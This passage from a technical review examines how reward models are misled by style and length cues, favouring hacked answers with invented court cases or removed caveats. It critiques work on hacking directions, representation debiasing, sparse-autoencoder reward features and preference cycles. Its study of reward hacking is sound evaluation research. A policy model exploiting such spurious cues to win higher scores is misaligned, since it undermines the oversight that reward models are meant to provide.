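To estimate how much of each hacking direction is style, the researchers built a style direction from good answers with kinds of flaw that the edit had not targeted. They subtracted the average hidden state of the shortest quarter of these answers from that of the longest quarter. The hacking directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.40 with this style direction, ranging from 0.17 to 0.65 across models, so they overlap with style, but most of each one is separate from it.

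The style direction may track length closely whenever length varies. Liu and colleagues argue that it represents more than length, because movement along it correlates at only 0.20 with the difference in token count between the hacked and good answers. But they had matched the answers for length, which leaves little variation to correlate with. In Skywork-V2-Qwen3, the correlation was 0.74 for invented court cases, which made answers 44 tokens longer on average, and −0.02 for removed caveats, where 85 percent of pairs differed by five tokens or fewer.

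The hacking directions also had an average cosine similarity of 0.24 with the reward head, w. This figure had to be positive because each direction was averaged only over pairs where the model scored the hacked answer higher, meaning w·(h_hacked − h_good) was above zero. When all the training pairs were included, the average similarity was −0.05.

In another experiment, removing only the style direction lowered accuracy on the targeted flaws by 0.8 points, removing only the rest of the hacking directions raised it by 5.3, and removing the whole directions raised it by 16.7. The researchers conclude that hacking arises from directions that interact. However, the reward head is a plain weighted sum, so directions can't interact in it. The same pattern can appear without interaction because accuracy changes only when one answer's score overtakes the other's. Suppose style gives a hacked answer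 a lead of 0.5, other hacking cues add another 0.5, and everything else subtracts 0.3. Removing either style or the other cues still leaves the hacked answer ahead by 0.2, while removing both puts it behind.

Style is sometimes a useful cue. In the smallest InternLM2 model, removing the style direction lowered the score by 15.4 points on the targeted flaws and 11.2 on the others, so that direction must have helped the model recognize good answers.

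The researchers computed each hacking direction from very few misleading pairs, with an average of 9, and four of the 31 directions come from only three. A hidden state in these models has 1,024 to 6,144 numbers, so an average over three pairs will include much that is specific to those answers. The directions must still contain something that the pairs share, because the edits work on hundreds of new pairs. GPT-5-mini wrote all the hacked legal answers, so part of what those answers share could be its writing style. Other authors wrote the *LLMBar* pairs, and there the edit helped with off-topic answers but not with polished answers with a hidden flaw.

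### Splitting the representation

Instead of editing the head, one can give it a hidden representation from which the misleading part is already gone. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove conditions under which this is possible. They assume that a few hidden variables Z determine the text T through a reversible function:

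T = g(Z)

A measurable proxy S, such as length, represents the bias. The variables that depend on S form the spurious part, Z_S, and the largest set that is independent of S forms the bias-free part, Z_C. The theorem also requires S to have enough influence that any event not defined by Z_C alone has different probabilities for at least two values of S. A model that reproduces the joint distribution of texts and S then recovers Z_C, possibly transformed in a reversible way. The recovered representation contains all the information in Z_C and none of the information in Z_S.

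This guarantee is stronger than that of linear erasure because it covers nonlinear effects. But "bias-free" here means only "independent of S". If S is length, the method, like residualization, discards any aspect of quality that varies with length.

A second theorem requires several raters instead of a measure of the bias. Each rater's scores must be weighted sums of some of the hidden variables. If the texts and raters vary enough, the method can recover the variables that all the raters use. These are the bias-free variables only if every rater uses all the bias-free variables and no spurious variable influences every rater, so if all the raters favor long answers, for example, the method will include length in its measure of quality.

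To apply the first theorem, Ng and colleagues trained a network to compress each text into two groups of variables and reconstruct the text from them. The training penalized any dependence between the bias-free group and S. They used BERT and GPT-2, both small by current standards. On artificial data with known hidden variables, the recovered and true bias-free variables predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83.

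They also built two biased text collections. In one, the phrase "Yes, you are right." usually accompanied correct answers during training. In the other, positive shoe reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. They then weakened or reversed these links in the test data and recorded each model's lowest accuracy. Their method's lowest accuracies on the two collections were 0.63 and 0.60, compared with 0.47 and 0.31 for an ordinary reward model trained on BERT's vectors.

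An experiment on the shoe reviews tested which part of the representation was responsible. The bias score measures how much the model relies on the colour and size cues, so lower is better.

| Input to the reward model | Lowest accuracy | Average bias |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-free part | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Spurious part | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Both parts | 0.55 | 0.42 |

The split greatly reduces the bias but raises the lowest accuracy by only 0.05, from 0.55 to 0.60, which is not far above guessing. The larger rise, from 0.31 to 0.55, comes from replacing BERT's vectors with the new representation before anything is removed. The "preferred answer" for a review was the correct sentiment label, so these results are weak evidence of how the method would handle quality in essays or chatbot answers.

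### Reading the reward from a middle layer

The final score may also leave out information available earlier in the model. In an appendix, Mukherjee and Sitaram report that scalar reward models form the reward in the middle of the network, and that it can be read better from a middle layer than from the reward head. Their measure of this rises from 0.055 at the end to 0.355 at the best layer.

This would fit their finding that probes on a judge's hidden states can match human labels better than the judge's verdicts do. However, the appendix doesn't name the measure behind these two figures or say that the comparison is with human labels. Choosing the best of many layers also favours the middle of the network. The result justifies testing reward models in the same way as judges, with a separate set of texts for choosing the layer, but it is weak evidence that their hidden states track quality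 better than their scores do.

### Breaking a score into sparse features

The methods so far look for directions that researchers have specified in advance, such as style or a kind of flaw. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of directions from the hidden states and describes each state using only a few of them. The usual equations are

z = TopK(W_enc(h − b))

ĥ = W_dec z + b

W_enc calculates how strongly each dictionary feature is present in the hidden state h. TopK sets all but the K largest values to zero, and W_dec adds up the remaining features to make ĥ, a reconstruction of h. The vector b is a constant offset. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible without labels. Researchers hope that each feature will respond to one recognizable property of the text.

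Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, put such a dictionary inside a reward model. They trained it on 50 million text sequences, using hidden states from the middle layer of Llama 3 models. In the 8-billion-parameter model, this gives 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any text. They then removed the later layers and trained a reward head on the features, keeping the dictionary fixed but adjusting the layers before it. The score is

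r = Σ zᵢwᵢ, summed over the features i

so each feature's contribution is its activation times its weight. To name the features, the researchers collected passages that activated each one and had GPT-4o describe what they had in common. The paper gives four main examples:

| GPT-4o's label | Weight | One of the passages that activated the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.00080 | The final line of a multiple-choice mathematics answer |
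| Ethical considerations | +0.00071 | "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." |
| Derogatory and offensive | −0.00083 | A joke about an American, a Brit and a German in a bar |
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.00088 | Advice to delete the evidence of a hack |

None of these labels describes how good an answer is, apart from its safety. The feature for calculations would presumably also be active for a wrong calculation. The passage in the second row is a stock chatbot closing line unrelated to ethics, so that feature may partly detect chatbot style.

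The features give some control over the score. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety feature, the scores of good answers to safety prompts rose, while other scores hardly changed. Their model scored 73.6 percent on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a strong ordinary reward model. Replacing the trained dictionary with random starting weights still gave 68.4 percent, so most of the performance doesn't depend on meaningful features. A high score on this benchmark also is not evidence that the features track quality, because length alone predicted the preferred answer with an accuracy of 0.96 in Mukherjee and Sitaram's tests.

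*SparseRM* (2025) comes closer to identifying features for correctness. It selects the features of Gemma-2-9b-it that best separate preferred from rejected answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. It links four of the top ten to judging whether a statement is correct. Their labels are "WRONG, untrue remarks", "Negation or disagreement", "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling" and "Concluding or summarizing statements". But the true answer to a question about a misconception often denies something, so a feature that only detected negation could also help separate preferred from rejected answers.

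*Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues, 2025) reports features in Gemma-2-2b's residual stream that help distinguish machine-written from human text. It also examines how these features vary between subject areas and between the models that wrote the text. If one chatbot wrote most of the preferred answers in a training set, a reward head trained on it could give such a feature a large weight.

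### Would a quality feature survive a change of style?

These results don't show that any feature labeled "accurate" or "well reasoned" responds to the same quality in every style. GPT-4o bases each label on the passages that activate the feature. In ordinary text, accurate passages also tend to be tidy and formal, so GPT-4o could give the same label to a feature for accuracy and a feature for textbook prose.

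RM-Bench's six answers to each prompt could help distinguish features for correctness from features for presentation. As with the edited Everest replies, a correctness feature should respond to the error but not the style, while a presentation feature should respond to the style but not the error. Zhang and colleagues ran their model on RM-Bench, but in their main experiments they used the benchmark to collect passages for labelling and to find a safety feature, not to make this comparison.

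A correctness feature could also fail the test because TopK keeps only a fixed number of features. Adding headings to an answer may activate formatting features, which could push the correctness feature out. Its activation would then fall to zero even though the hidden state still contained the information. Researchers should therefore also record each feature's value before applying TopK.

### When no single score fits

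Even if a model represents several kinds of quality well, a reward model has to combine them into one score. Suppose three people rank three replies to the Everest question, all of them true:

| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One who wants a quick answer | Brief | Detailed | Formatted |
| One who wants an explanation | Detailed | Formatted | Brief |
| One who skims | Formatted | Brief | Detailed |

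Each person is consistent, but two out of three prefer the brief reply to the detailed one, the detailed one to the formatted one, and the formatted one to the brief one. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use a cycle like this to show why no score can fit the pooled preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a two-thirds majority requires a lead of log 2, or about 0.69. The three leads would then add up to 2.08. But for any set of scores,

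(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + (r₃ − r₁) = 0

A reward model does best by giving all three replies the same score, which predicts that people will split evenly. This adds 0.057 to the average loss for these comparisons. If the majorities were only 51 percent, it would add 0.0002, so the strength of the cycles matters more than whether any exist.

Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess loss, its loss beyond that of a perfect predictor of the pooled preferences, into two parts. Embedding loss arises when the model's representation can't distinguish answers that people treat differently. Agreement cost arises when no single score fits the preferences visible in the representation. In the example, all of the loss is agreement cost if the representation distinguishes all three replies. If it can't distinguish the brief reply from the formatted one, the cycle disappears and all of the loss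 is embedding loss.

They prove, under a few assumptions, that adding detail to a representation never raises a lower bound on the embedding loss and never reduces a lower bound on the agreement cost. In experiments with ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total loss was often lowest with a representation of intermediate size. More detail doesn't have to worsen the best possible fit, because an unrestricted reward head could ignore the added detail if the earlier information is still intact. The intermediate optimum therefore probably reflects limits on the head, the training or the amount of data.

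Some apparent disagreements may not reflect lasting tastes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes genuine preferences from responses by people who have no preference, measurement errors, and preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever features stand out. Formatting stands out, so it could easily shape these constructed preferences. Asking the same people again, with the answers reordered and the question reworded, would show which cycles persist.

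A single score for factual correctness can exist even where no single score fits people's overall preferences, because grading against an answer key can't rank a first answer above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first.
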